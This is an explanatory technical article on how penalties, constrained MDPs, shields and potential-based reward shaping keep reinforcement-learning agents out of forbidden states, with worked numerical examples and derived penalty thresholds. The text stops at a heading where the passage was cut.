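# Penalties for forbidden actions in reinforcement learning and what they guarantee

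## What is a penalty in reinforcement learning, and what could it guarantee?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that a designer attaches to events, such as a delivered parcel or a won game. A penalty is a negative reward, meant to discourage what the designer does not want. In their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto suggest that a can-collecting robot might get negative rewards when it bumps into things or "when somebody yells at it".

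In their worked example, the robot earns 1 for every can and loses 3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. This penalty discourages a flat battery but doesn't forbid it. If searching on a low charge brings in enough cans and the battery rarely dies, the best policy is to keep searching and accept the occasional loss of 3. Whether a penalty can also work as a prohibition depends on its size, the task, and what one means by "work".

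### A delivery robot with a shortcut

Suppose a robot delivers parcels across a floor divided into cells. At every move it is in some state (the cell it stands on) and takes an action (step to a neighbouring cell, or stay). Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state, which may involve chance. Reaching the destination gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, which is one complete run of the task. The permitted route takes 8 moves. A shortcut takes 4, but its second move enters a restricted cell. All other moves give no reward, so a robot that stays put gets 0. A task in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action is called a Markov decision process, or MDP.

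The agent maximises the return, which is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward on move n is multiplied by γ to the power n−1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, interprets discounting by γ as assuming a chance of 1−γ that the interaction ends at the next step. For the delivery robot γ is 0.95, so its rewards are weighted as if the run had a 5% chance of ending after each move.

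| Course of action | Return with no penalty | With a penalty of 1 | With a penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted route | 10 × 0.95⁷ = 6.98 | 6.98 | 6.98 |
| Shortcut | 10 × 0.95³ = 8.57 | 7.62 | 3.82 |
| Staying put | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The value of a state is the expected return from that state onward under a given policy. If the robot follows the permitted route, the starting cell has a value of 6.98 and the next cell has a value of 7.35, because the reward of 10 is one move nearer. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. With no rule about the restricted cell, the optimal policy is to take the shortcut.

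### Three ways to forbid the cell

The simplest method is to subtract a penalty. When a detector (the code, sensor or model that decides whether a violation has occurred) registers the robot in the restricted cell, the reward for that move drops by P. The agent still maximises a single number, the expected sum of γⁿ⁻¹ × (reward on move n, minus P if the detector fired), so a point lost to the penalty counts the same as a point lost to a slow route. The shortcut loses 0.95 × P because the violation comes on the second move, which gives the last two columns of the table. The shortcut still scores highest with a penalty of 1, but not with a penalty of 5. The threshold penalty, above which every optimal policy keeps out of the cell, is between these two values.

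A designer can also leave the reward alone and count violations in a separate ledger. Entering the cell then carries a cost of 1, any other move a cost of 0, and the problem becomes:

maximise the expected return, subject to: expected total cost ≤ d

where d is a budget that the designer picks. This is a constrained Markov decision process. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count this version, with a budget on the expected total, among the most popular formulations in the field, and in their definition the cost has a discount factor of its own. With a budget of 0 the delivery robot must go the long way round. With a budget of 0.1 and no discounting of the cost, something odd happens: the best policy takes the shortcut in one run out of ten, for an expected return of 7.14, and it satisfies the constraint perfectly. A fixed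 penalty does not single out that mixture. Below the threshold the best policy always takes the shortcut, and above it never does. The two approaches are close relatives all the same, since many algorithms solve the constrained problem by turning the cost back into a penalty and adjusting its weight, the multiplier, as training proceeds.

The designer can also make forbidden actions impossible by using a shield, a component outside the policy that blocks or replaces them before the robot executes them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places to put one. A shield placed before the learner gives it a list of safe actions to choose from, while a shield placed after the learner replaces any unsafe action it chooses. With either shield, the delivery robot cannot enter the restricted cell from one step away, however much reward the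 shortcut would bring.

A shield has to look more than one step ahead. A car that approaches a cliff too fast has broken no rule yet, but it can no longer brake in time, so the shield must also keep it out of such irrecoverable states. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank that holds 100 litres. Its inflow valve, once open, has to stay open for three seconds, and up to 2 litres a second may come in while nothing flows out. The shield therefore prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Computing this limit requires a model of how the tank behaves, whereas a penalty needs only a detector. Alshiekh and colleagues concede that needing some such model is the method's main downside.

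### Boundary rules and contact rules

The delivery robot's rule puts an area off limits. Another common kind of rule forbids contact, and current benchmarks contain both. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a suite of simulated robot tasks, each with a reward and a separate cost. In the Circle task, the agent earns reward by orbiting a fixed point at a set radius and incurs a cost whenever it leaves the permitted zone. The reward conflicts with the rule, and on the hardest level, an agent trained with PPO, a standard algorithm that here ignores the cost, circles outside the boundary for the entire episode.

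Contact costs in the same suite take several forms. Hitting a solid obstacle incurs a fixed cost. The cost of entering a pass-through hazard can increase with how deep the agent goes. A six-legged walker incurs a cost each time a foot that it should keep raised touches the floor. In the Push task, where the agent pushes a block towards a goal, only the agent's own contact with hazards incurs a cost, so the block can pass through them without one. This rule is sensible for a benchmark but would be a poor choice for a warehouse in which the hazards represented people.

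Some rules also concern other moving agents. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, the robot must not crash into a moving opponent, and *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a game in which an adversary must not catch the learner. A rule protecting a bystander would have the same formula, but the rule in that game protects the learner. When people talk about forbidding harm, they usually mean harm to others, and somebody has to design a detector for that harm before a rule can forbid it.

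### Whose behaviour does the guarantee cover?

People say that a method "guarantees" safety and mean quite different things by it. Some of the differences concern whose behaviour is at issue.

The optimal policy is defined mathematically, whether or not anyone ever finds it. We can tell from the table that the delivery robot's optimal policy obeys the rule at a penalty of 5, without training a robot. The learned policy is what training produces after a finite number of steps, and it may fall well short of the optimum. The agent's behavior during training is a third case, because the agent has to try actions to find out their rewards. A robot that knows nothing about the floor and learns only from penalties has to enter the restricted cell at least once before it can learn anything from the penalty.

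The gaps between these show up in experiments. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a simulated car to drive around a block, with a penalty and a restart for every crash into a wall. Without a shield, the car's rewards rose over time, but it was still crashing when the simulation ended. A car trained with a shield, and with no extra punishment for the actions the shield corrected, never crashed. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* reports that an unshielded agent in a grid world with lava settled on a reasonable reward but kept committing violations throughout training. Tomilin and colleagues compared four constrained methods on a humanoid with a speed limit. All four ended within the cost budget, but three had exceeded it earlier.

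Wachi and colleagues sort algorithms by whether they guarantee safety during training or only after convergence. A guarantee of the second kind doesn't cover the policy you have if you stop training before it converges. Several of the best-known algorithms, including Constrained Policy Optimization, have neither guarantee in their table. These can still be good algorithms, but the case for their safety has to rest on measurements.

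Guarantees that cover training also have conditions. The guarantee in *ProSh* (2025), a shielding method that needs no model of the environment in advance, depends on the accuracy of a learned estimate of future risk, which is likely to be least accurate early in training. The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues rely on a hand-made abstraction of the environment. Their proof covers every learner, but only in environments that behave as the abstraction allows, because the construction counts the shield as successful whenever the real environment departs from the abstraction.

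### What does it promise?

The strongest of the usual guarantees is that no violation ever occurs. Weaker ones are that the expected number of violations is low, or that an episode is unlikely to contain any.

Suppose two delivery robots make 1,000 runs each. The first enters a restricted cell once in each of ten runs. The second enters it ten times in a single run and never in the other 999. Both average 0.01 violations per run, but the chance that a run contains any violation is 1% for the first robot and 0.1% for the second. Which measure matters more depends on the harm an entry does. The count matters if the cell is a freshly mopped floor, but the chance of any entry matters more if a single entry could kill someone.

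Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of at least one violation is never larger than the expected number of violations, because every run with a violation adds at least 1 to the count. A budget of 0.01 on the expected count therefore caps the probability at 1%. A low probability does not guarantee a low expected count, however. If a robot breaks down inside the restricted cell in 1% of its runs and stays there for 500 moves each time, it averages 5 violations per run when every move counts. The cap on the probability also fails when violations are discounted. At γ = 0.95, a violation on move 60 counts for less than 0.05, so a policy that is certain to break the rule on that move fits within a budget of 0.05.

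In published results, a policy called "safe" may still incur costs. Tomilin and colleagues, for example, call a policy safe when its cost per episode, averaged over 128 test episodes, stays below 25. This is a good criterion for comparing algorithms, but it limits only the average cost, which can be well above zero.

The chance of at least one violation also grows with the number of runs, even if it is low for each run. If each run independently has a 1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one in 100 runs is 63%.

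*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows why loosening a shield a little does not necessarily keep the probability of violation below a chosen limit. A classical shield guarantees that no violation ever occurs by blocking every action with any chance of leading to one, which may be most actions. The usual relaxation blocks an action only if it raises the risk by more than a set factor. But each action is assessed separately, and risks that are acceptable one at a time can add up to more than the limit.

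They also prove that no shield can both enforce a probability limit and leave unchanged every policy that already meets it. In everyday terms, their counterexample is a coin toss that sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a forbidden one. The rule allows at most a 50% chance of going through a forbidden door. A policy that takes the forbidden door only in the left room is within the limit, and so is one that takes it only in the right room. A shield that leaves both policies unchanged must also allow a policy that takes the forbidden door in both rooms, which exceeds the limit because the agent always goes through a forbidden door. The shield can't prevent this because it uses only the current room to decide, while the limit applies to both rooms together.

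If a policy never breaks the rule, its expected number of violations and its probability of violation are both zero, and a low expected undiscounted count implies a low probability. But a guarantee about the optimal policy, the learned policy or the agent's behavior during training does not in general imply either of the others. A shield placed behind the learner can prevent every violation during training while the underlying policy still chooses forbidden actions, which is why Alshiekh and colleagues insist that the shield stay on afterwards. An agent trained only on recorded data breaks no rules during training because it takes no actions, but it may break them once deployed. Similarly, a calculation showing that the optimal policy keeps the delivery robot out of the restricted cell remains correct even if every policy learned in practice drives the robot through it.

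## How does a negative reward change what an agent learns?

An agent may receive a penalty several moves after the decision that led to it. The delivery robot chooses a shortcut on its first move and is penalized for it on its second. To change that choice, the learning algorithm has to propagate the penalty back to the first move.

### Carrying the loss back

Q-learning, one of the classic algorithms, does this with a table. For each state s and action a, the table holds an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every move, with reward r and next state s′, the algorithm corrects one entry:

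new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (highest Q in s′) − old Q(s, a)]

The term in brackets is the difference between what the move turned out to be worth and the old estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of that difference the algorithm corrects in each update.

Suppose the robot has already learned the floor without any rule, and the designer then switches on a detector with a penalty of 5. The doorway is the cell just before the restricted one, and for now the robot cannot stop or turn back there. α is 0.5, and the robot always takes the action with the highest entry.

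In the first run, the algorithm updates the entry for the shortcut at the start after move 1, before the penalty comes, so the entry stays at 8.57. Move 2 brings −5 and leads to a cell still worth 9.5, so this move was worth −5 + 0.95 × 9.5 = 4.03. The doorway entry drops halfway to that value, from 9.03 to 6.53. In the second run, move 1 leads to a doorway that now has a lower value.

| | Going on from the doorway | Shortcut, at the start | Permitted route, at the start |
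|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 9.03 | 8.57 | 6.98 |
| After run 1 | 6.53 | 8.57 | 6.98 |
| After run 2 | 5.28 | 7.39 | 6.98 |
| After run 3 | 4.65 | 6.20 | 6.98 |

The robot therefore breaks the rule three times before the penalty lowers its estimate for the shortcut enough to change its choice. With a smaller α, this would take longer. From the fourth run on, the robot uses the permitted route. Its estimate for the shortcut stays at 6.20, although the true value is now 3.82, because it no longer takes the shortcut and so collects no new data about it.

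With a penalty of P, the shortcut is worth 8.57 − 0.95 × P and the permitted route is worth 6.98, so the two are equal when P is 1.59 / 0.95, or about 1.67. If the penalty is any larger, an optimal robot that begins at the start avoids the shortcut.

A penalty that deters a robot starting in one place may not deter a robot starting somewhere else. If the robot can turn back in the doorway, going on from there is worth 9.03 − P and turning back is worth 0.95 × 6.98 = 6.63, so going on is better until P exceeds 2.39. With a penalty of 2, the optimal policy avoids the cell when the robot begins at its usual starting point but drives through it when the robot begins in the doorway. A general bound on the size of a penalty has to account for these different starting points.

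Policy-gradient methods, which include PPO, adjust the policy's probabilities directly. They run the current policy many times, then make actions from better-than-average runs more likely and those from worse runs less likely. If the robot takes each route half the time and the penalty is 5, the average return is 5.40. The permitted route's return is 1.58 above that average and the shortcut's is 1.58 below it, so the next policy takes the permitted route more often. The tipping point is again a penalty of 1.67, because these methods compare the same two returns.

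### Negative compared with what?

In a task that never ends, the optimal policy depends on the differences between rewards, not on whether they are negative. With γ at 0.95, subtracting 1 from every reward lowers every policy's discounted return by 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20, so the ranking of policies stays the same. An agent that gets −1 for an ordinary move and −6 for a violation has the same optimal policy as one that gets 0 and −5, because the difference is 5 in both cases.

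Adding the same constant to every reward can still affect learning. According to *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022), it acts like a change in the agent's initial value estimates. If the constant is negative and the estimates start at zero, untried actions look better than tried ones, so the agent explores more.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) points out that adding a constant to every reward can change the optimal policy in tasks that end. This is because the agent stops receiving the constant when the episode stops. Designers often add such a constant, usually as a small penalty for each move to make the agent hurry.

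Suppose the delivery robot receives a negative reward for every move, the penalty for entering the restricted cell stays at 5, and a charging dock one move from the start ends the run with no reward.

| Step cost | Permitted route | Shortcut, with penalty | Dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.98 | 3.82 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.11 | −1 |
| 1.2 | −1.09 | −0.63 | −1.2 |
| 2 | −6.48 | −3.60 | −2 |

At a step cost of 1.2, the optimal robot breaks the rule even though the penalty is unchanged, because the permitted route's four extra moves now lose more reward than the violation does. At a step cost of 2, the robot abandons the task and drives to the dock. The same arithmetic applies when the way out is harmful. If a stairwell replaces the dock and falling down it carries a penalty of 5, the best policy is to drive down the stairs once the step cost passes about 3.26.

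*DERAIL* (2020), a collection of small diagnostic tasks, includes a minimal version of the problem. An agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. It should keep moving between the first two states if every move gives a reward of +1, but end the episode immediately if every move gives −1.

The effect also appears in trained agents. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) tested GAIL, a method that infers a reward from demonstrations, in several gridworlds. When the inferred rewards were all positive, the agents failed every task and ran every episode to the time limit. Agents with all-negative rewards did well when completing the task was the only way to end an episode. When an episode could also end in other ways, they had shorter episodes but succeeded less often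 than agents with rewards designed to be neutral.

People who train simulated walkers have long added an "alive bonus" for every moment the body stays upright. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) recommends a measure of this kind and says the literature had put too little emphasis on the danger of combining negative rewards with termination. But the bonus also shifts the reward, and it can be too large. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compared bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a two-legged walker, and 1 did best. A basic gait was too hard to discover without a bonus, and when the bonus was too large, the algorithm collected it and neglected the rest of the reward.

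### Constraints that cut off future reward

Termination can also deter violations. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged robot with a method called Constraints as Terminations. When the robot exceeds a limit, such as one on joint torque, the algorithm multiplies the reward for that move and all later ones by 1 − δ, where δ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the violation. On average, this is equivalent to ending the run with probability δ, though the simulation continues. The robot therefore loses more from a violation when it has more reward left to earn.

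Designers normally penalize high power use and jerky movement. The factor 1 − δ shrinks those penalties along with the rest of the reward, so a robot with negative rewards ahead of it can gain from the shrinking. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* while designing the reward for a four-legged robot with an arm, simulated under lunar gravity.

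Suppose a move receives a reward of 1 for the task and a penalty of 3 for power use, for a total of −2. If the robot also exceeds a torque limit, the total rises to −1.5 when δ is 0.25 and to 0 when δ is 1, so the violation reduces the move's net penalty. High torque and high power tend to occur together, so this reduction applies just when the power penalty is most needed.

They make every reward term non-negative, so a violation can only reduce the return. The robot's penalty for power use becomes a bonus of exp(−power/μ), where μ is a scaling constant. The bonus is 1 at zero power and shrinks towards 0 as power rises. If the move above uses power equal to three times μ and the terms have equal weights, it earns 1 + 0.05 = 1.05, and a violation with δ = 0.25 cuts this to 0.79.

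The algebra is correct, and the rule is easy to follow. How much it helps in practice is unknown, because the study's comparison policies drop constraints and none of them restores the penalties. Chane-Sane and colleagues had already assumed non-negative rewards, so the newer paper mainly explains what happens when a designer overlooks that assumption. The remedy is also incomplete, because when δ is 1, the move earns nothing whether the robot used a little power or a lot.

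The constraints clearly reduced torque violations. The robot exceeded its knee-torque limit 0.006% of the time, compared with 13.92% for a policy trained with only the hard constraints, those for which any violation sets δ to 1. But it spent 11.58% of the time above its speed limit of 0.25 m/s. Some targets were 2.5 metres away and a run lasted 10 seconds, so a robot that respected the limit would need the whole run to reach them. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues say that a limit with δ capped below 1 is a strong preference and guarantees nothing. As with a negative reward, the policy can still violate the limit if doing so earns enough reward elsewhere.

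### Walking along a cliff

So far the robot has always taken the action it rated highest. A learner also has to try other actions, and some of those will be mistakes. The standard example is a gridworld in which the start and the goal lie at opposite ends of a cliff. Each move gives a reward of -1. Stepping off the cliff gives -100 and returns the agent to the start. The shortest path runs along the edge. The agent picks a random direction on 10% of its moves.

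Q-learning learns the path along the edge. Its update uses the highest Q-value in the next state, which assumes the agent will take the best action there, so random slips don't lower the values of moves along the edge. The learned values are correct for the optimal policy, but the agent keeps falling off because it sometimes moves at random.

SARSA differs from Q-learning in one term of the update, where it uses the Q of the action the agent actually takes next, including slips. One direction in four leads over the edge, so each move beside the cliff has a 2.5% chance of a fall, which is an average loss of 2.5. Walking one row further in adds only two moves to the trip. SARSA therefore learns to keep away from the edge, and it collects more reward during training than Q-learning does, even though Q-learning finds the better path. If exploration is gradually reduced to zero, both end up on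 the edge path.

The textbook chapter *On-Policy Learning* gives figures for a similar grid, where an agent that makes no random moves does best by going up from the first state.

| Algorithm | Value of going up | Value of going right |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 23.28 | 19.48 |
| SARSA, 10% random moves | 13.95 | 13.04 |
| SARSA, 20% random moves | 7.90 | 9.27 |

The rewards are the same in every row, but the better action changes when the agent explores more. The chapter suggests SARSA for an agent that will keep exploring after deployment, and Q-learning for one that trains offline and then stops.

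Relatives of Q-learning can also learn this caution through entropy regularisation, a common technique that gives an agent a bonus for keeping its choices random. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) applied it to an agent walking near a cliff. Fewer actions are safe close to the edge, so a policy that avoids falling has to be less random there and earns less of the bonus. When the bonus had more weight, the agent walked further from the edge and took longer to reach its goal.

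### Caution before competence

Keeping two rows back from a cliff is sensible. Refusing to leave the start is a failure, and penalties can cause that too.

Early in training, the delivery robot moves more or less at random. Each time it sets out, it might have a 50% chance of ending up in the restricted cell and a 5% chance of reaching the destination instead. With a penalty of 5, setting out would be worth about 0.05 × 6.98 − 0.5 × 4.75, or roughly −2, while staying put is worth 0. A policy-gradient method will make staying put more likely, which leaves the robot with even fewer chances to find the destination. Training therefore moves away from the optimal policy, even though the penalty is well above 1.67 and that policy is exactly what the designer wants.

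When Chane-Sane and colleagues let any constraint violation remove all future reward, their robot ended with an average reward of 0. With the graded version, it scored 682.9 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. They suspect that the untrained robot always violated at least one of the more than 60 constraint terms, so it never received any reward to learn from. To avoid this, they raised the maximum share of future reward that a violation could remove (the maximum δ) from 0.05 to 0.25 during training for most constraints. Only collisions and hard foot impacts had the full cut-off from the start. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues use a similar schedule.

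An agent trained only on penalties can learn to do nothing, because doing nothing avoids them all. When *RLVP* (2026), which combines a reward for the outcome with penalties for steps along the way, tested the penalties alone, task success fell to zero in every repetition. The paper advises designers to keep the outcome reward as the main signal and to pair each penalty with a credit for doing the right thing.

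Some designers also reward the agent for moving. In *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a car-like robot loses 500 points for a crash and 100 for a lesser collision, and gains 500 for escaping the dead end. It also earns a small reward for speed and turning, partly to discourage freezing.

A policy that collapses under a penalty does not always become overly cautious. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a robot arm that has to reach a goal among pillars. In preliminary runs where a collision ended the episode, the policy without an added safety term reached a collision rate of 100%. The reward included a penalty of 0.05 per step and 0.2 for a collision, so the agent may have learned to collide to end the episode early, but the paper treats the result as a failure to learn. It avoided the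 problem by letting the arm pass through the pillars and penalizing each step inside them.

### Rewards that leave the best policy alone

A designer can also help a struggling learner with hints, by paying it for progress towards the goal. Hints can backfire in the same way as penalties, unless they have a particular form. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one can add the following amount to the reward for any move from s to s′ without changing which policies are optimal:

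γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ assigns a number to every state. In tasks that end, the standard convention sets Φ to zero in every state where an episode can end.

Suppose we try to use potential-based shaping to keep the robot out of the restricted cell, giving that cell a potential of −5 and every other cell 0. The robot receives 0.95 × (−5) − 0 = −4.75 on entering and 0 − (−5) = +5 on leaving. It enters on move 2 and leaves on move 3, so after discounting these rewards are −4.51 and +4.51. They cancel, and the shortcut is still worth 8.57.

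The same cancellation happens along any path. Each later state's potential is added once and subtracted once, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that single moves around a loop may earn a positive bonus, but no policy can raise its total by looping. Ng and colleagues also showed that, without further assumptions about the task, no other kind of added reward has this guarantee.

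Potential-based shaping cannot forbid an action that the original reward favours, because that would require changing the optimal policy, and shaping is designed to leave it unchanged. Shaping does change where learning starts. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a Q-learner with shaping makes the same updates as one without it whose table starts at the values of the potential function Φ.

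The guarantee also covers only the optimal policy. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained PPO agents to cross a small grid with a line of lava and a single gap. Stepping into the lava ended the episode with a task reward of 0. In the first 500,000 training steps, 53.3% of episodes ended in the lava when the reward was shaped with a potential based on the straight-line distance to the goal, compared with 22.5% without shaping.

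The cause is the rule that the potential must be 0 wherever an episode ends. The potential rose from −1 at the start towards 0 at the goal, but it also had to be 0 in the lava. Halfway across, a step into the lava therefore earned a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. The bonuses over a whole episode add up to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never optimal, but an agent that has rarely reached the goal cannot have learned this. A potential based on the shortest path around the obstacles did better, with a death rate of 28.9%, and the agents learned to cross faster than those without shaping.

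Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried a bonus without the special form. It added reward for each step closer to the goal but subtracted nothing for steps away, so an agent could collect it forever by stepping back and forth. This bonus did worse, and none of the 20 runs learned its task.

One experiment also lowered the potential on the cells next to the lava to warn the agent. The early death rate was 56.3%, no better than without the warning. The only way across is a gap in the same row as the lava, so the warning may also have discouraged the agent from using it.

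## How large must a penalty be for the best policy never to break the rule?

The delivery robot's threshold of 1.67 came from comparing two known routes. A designer who can't list every route can still find a large enough penalty. No run earns the robot more than 10, and staying put earns 0, so with a penalty above 10 for entering the restricted cell, going in can never beat staying put. That penalty is several times larger than necessary, but the designer only needs to know the largest reward on offer to set it. The argument relies on the penalty arriving on the same move as the bad decision, and in many tasks the decisive mistake comes before the penalized move.

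### When braking no longer helps

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) illustrates this with a car approaching a pedestrian. Suppose the car covers 4 metres per move, and each move of braking cuts that by 1 metre. If it brakes at once, it travels 3, 2 and then 1 metre, stopping after 6 metres in total. That is soon enough if the pedestrian is 7 metres ahead. If the pedestrian is only 5 metres ahead, the car will hit them whatever it does next, even though it has not yet broken a rule.

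The car that is 5 metres away is in an irrecoverable state, like the one that approached a cliff too fast to stop. Thomas and colleagues call an action unsafe if it leads to a violation or to an irrecoverable state. The designer only has to specify the violations. Listing the irrecoverable states as well would require knowing how the car brakes, and the penalty is meant to make that unnecessary. The penalty therefore has to be large enough to deter the last avoidable mistake, even though the agent receives the penalty some moves after making it.

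The length of the delay matters a great deal, so Thomas and colleagues assume that a violation happens within a fixed number of moves after it becomes inevitable. For the car, this is at most the time it takes to stop.

### Deriving the bound

Let every task reward lie between r_min and r_max, and let H be the largest number of moves from an unsafe action to the violation, counting the unsafe action as the first. A violation ends the task, and the agent then receives −C on every move forever. With a discount factor γ, this is equivalent to a single penalty of C/(1 − γ) at the moment of the violation.

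At best, an unsafe action earns the maximum reward for H moves before the charges begin:

r_max × (1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ) − C × γ^H/(1 − γ)

A safe action leads to a state from which the agent can stay safe forever. At worst it earns the minimum reward on every move, for a total of r_min/(1 − γ). The unsafe action's best case is below the safe action's worst case whenever

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

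This is Lemma 3.1 of Thomas and colleagues. Their assumption counts H from the irrecoverable state, but the algebra is correct only if H is counted from one move earlier, at the action that leads there. With their count, the exponent should be H + 1, which raises the first term by about 1% at γ = 0.99.

For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound gives:

| Moves until the violation (H) | Most the agent can earn first | Penalty per move, forever | The same penalty as a single charge |
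|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 0.11 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 173 |
| 500 | 99.3 | 151 | 15,120 |

Between the last two rows, the agent's possible gain rises by just over 50%, but the penalty needed becomes almost 90 times as large. Discounting causes nearly all of this increase. A loss 500 moves away counts for about 1/152 of its face value, so it must be about 152 times as large to count as much as an immediate loss.

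Agents that discount more steeply need far larger penalties. At H = 100, the penalty per move is about 0.11 for γ = 0.999 and 1.7 for γ = 0.99, but about 37,600 for γ = 0.9. Even at H = 10, an agent with γ = 0.5 needs a penalty of 1,023 on every move to deter it from an action that earns it less than 2.

One way around this is to cancel the discounting. In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024), which trains a separate value function for safety, the penalty for entering the unsafe region at time t is 1/(γ^t × (1 − γ)). Discounted back to the start of the run, every entry then has the same penalty. But the raw penalty becomes awkwardly large. At γ = 0.99, it rises from 100 at time 0 to about 15,200 at time 500. The agent's state also has to include the time.

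The bound in the lemma is sufficient but often not necessary, because it assumes that safe behaviour earns the minimum reward. Suppose safe driving can always earn at least 0.9 per move. Replacing r_min with 0.9 gives a negative C for H = 10 and H = 100, so no penalty is needed, because losing all future reward is already enough of a deterrent. At H = 500 the bound is still about 14. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) adapts the same comparison to agents that learn from recorded data and uses it to cap the estimated value of unsafe actions.

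The result above uses exact values, which nobody can compute without knowing how the environment behaves. Thomas and colleagues extend it to an agent with an imperfect model of the environment. For each action, the model returns a set of possible next states, and the agent judges the action by the worst of them. If the set always contains the true next state, and some action still has a pessimistic value of at least r_min/(1 − γ), then the agent's preferred action is safe. Where the model is imprecise, its sets are large and there may be no action that reaches this threshold, in which case the theorem gives no guarantee. SMBPO, their practical algorithm, follows this scheme only loosely.

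### Larger penalties also work

A designer who picks an enormous penalty to be on the safe side might worry about distorting the task. For the ideal optimal policy, this worry is unfounded. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, compare two problems. In the constrained problem, the agent maximises its return using only policies that never violate the rule. In the penalised problem, it may use any policy and maximises

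return − p × discounted risk

where p is a single charge for a violation. They prove that a finite threshold p* exists, and that for every p above it, every optimal policy of the penalised problem is also optimal for the constrained one. It never breaks the rule, and no other policy that never breaks the rule earns more.

Larger penalties do no harm because a policy that never violates the rule never incurs them. The delivery robot's permitted route is worth 6.98 whether the penalty is 5 or 5,000. Raising p lowers the returns of policies that violate the rule and does not change the ranking of the safe ones.

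For time in discrete steps, their sufficient threshold is:

p* = [R_doomed × (1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_leave − R_stay)/γ − V_low] / γ^T

Here T is the longest possible time from an irrecoverable state to the violation, and R_doomed is the highest reward available once safety is lost. R_leave is the highest reward for any action that does not lead to a safe state, R_stay is the lowest reward for one that does, and V_low is the lowest value of any safe state under the best safe policy. As in the lemma of Thomas and colleagues, the formula is what the agent can gain on its way to the violation, minus what it can count on by staying safe, divided by the discounting in between.

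Massiani and colleagues give the example of a robot on a shelf. The robot gets a reward of −1 per unit of time on the shelf, 0 once it reaches the far end, and +1 per unit of time while it is falling off the ledge. Suppose crossing the shelf takes 5 units of time and the fall takes 1. If a robot at the ledge doesn't discount future rewards, it loses 5 by crossing and gains 1 by falling, so the penalty for hitting the floor must exceed 6 to make crossing the better choice.

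Discounting can raise or lower the threshold. Massiani and colleagues weight a reward after time t by e^(−t/τ), so later rewards count for less when τ is small. In their formula, the threshold is 59 for τ = 0.2, because the penalty for hitting the floor is heavily discounted. It falls to about 4.2 for τ = 1.5, then climbs back towards 6 as τ grows, because the robot also gives more weight to the rest of the unpleasant crossing. A longer fall always raises the threshold in this example. With τ = 1, lengthening the fall from 1 unit of time to 5 raises the threshold from 4.4 to 295.

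Massiani and colleagues conclude that it is better to penalise the earlier of two states on the way to a failure. The designer would penalise the shelf robot at the ledge instead of at the floor, and the car as soon as its speed is too high for the distance. This removes the delay, but the designer has to know where the ledge is or, for the car, the braking distance at every speed.

### Rewards that raise the threshold

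The threshold also depends on where the task rewards lie. Massiani and colleagues computed this threshold for a simplified satellite that can fire a thruster towards or away from the planet. The satellite should settle at a certain distance, and it fails if it comes too close or drifts out of radio range. The discount factor is 0.6.

With a reward of 1 for being at rest at the right distance and 0 everywhere else, any positive penalty is enough. A satellite that can no longer avoid a crash can't come to rest there, so it gains nothing by failing. A designer might instead prefer to give a reward of 1 whenever the satellite is near the right distance, whatever its speed. The penalty then had to be 111, because a satellite can collect reward while passing through the target zone on its way to a crash.

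Another version of the task gave a reward of −1 for high speeds and deducted reward for fuel use, which raised the necessary penalty to 136. The expected rewards from some safe states were now so low that crashing was the better choice unless its penalty was large enough. Both changes raised the necessary penalty to more than 100 times the ordinary rewards, even though they look like harmless ways to help the learner.

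### What the theorem assumes

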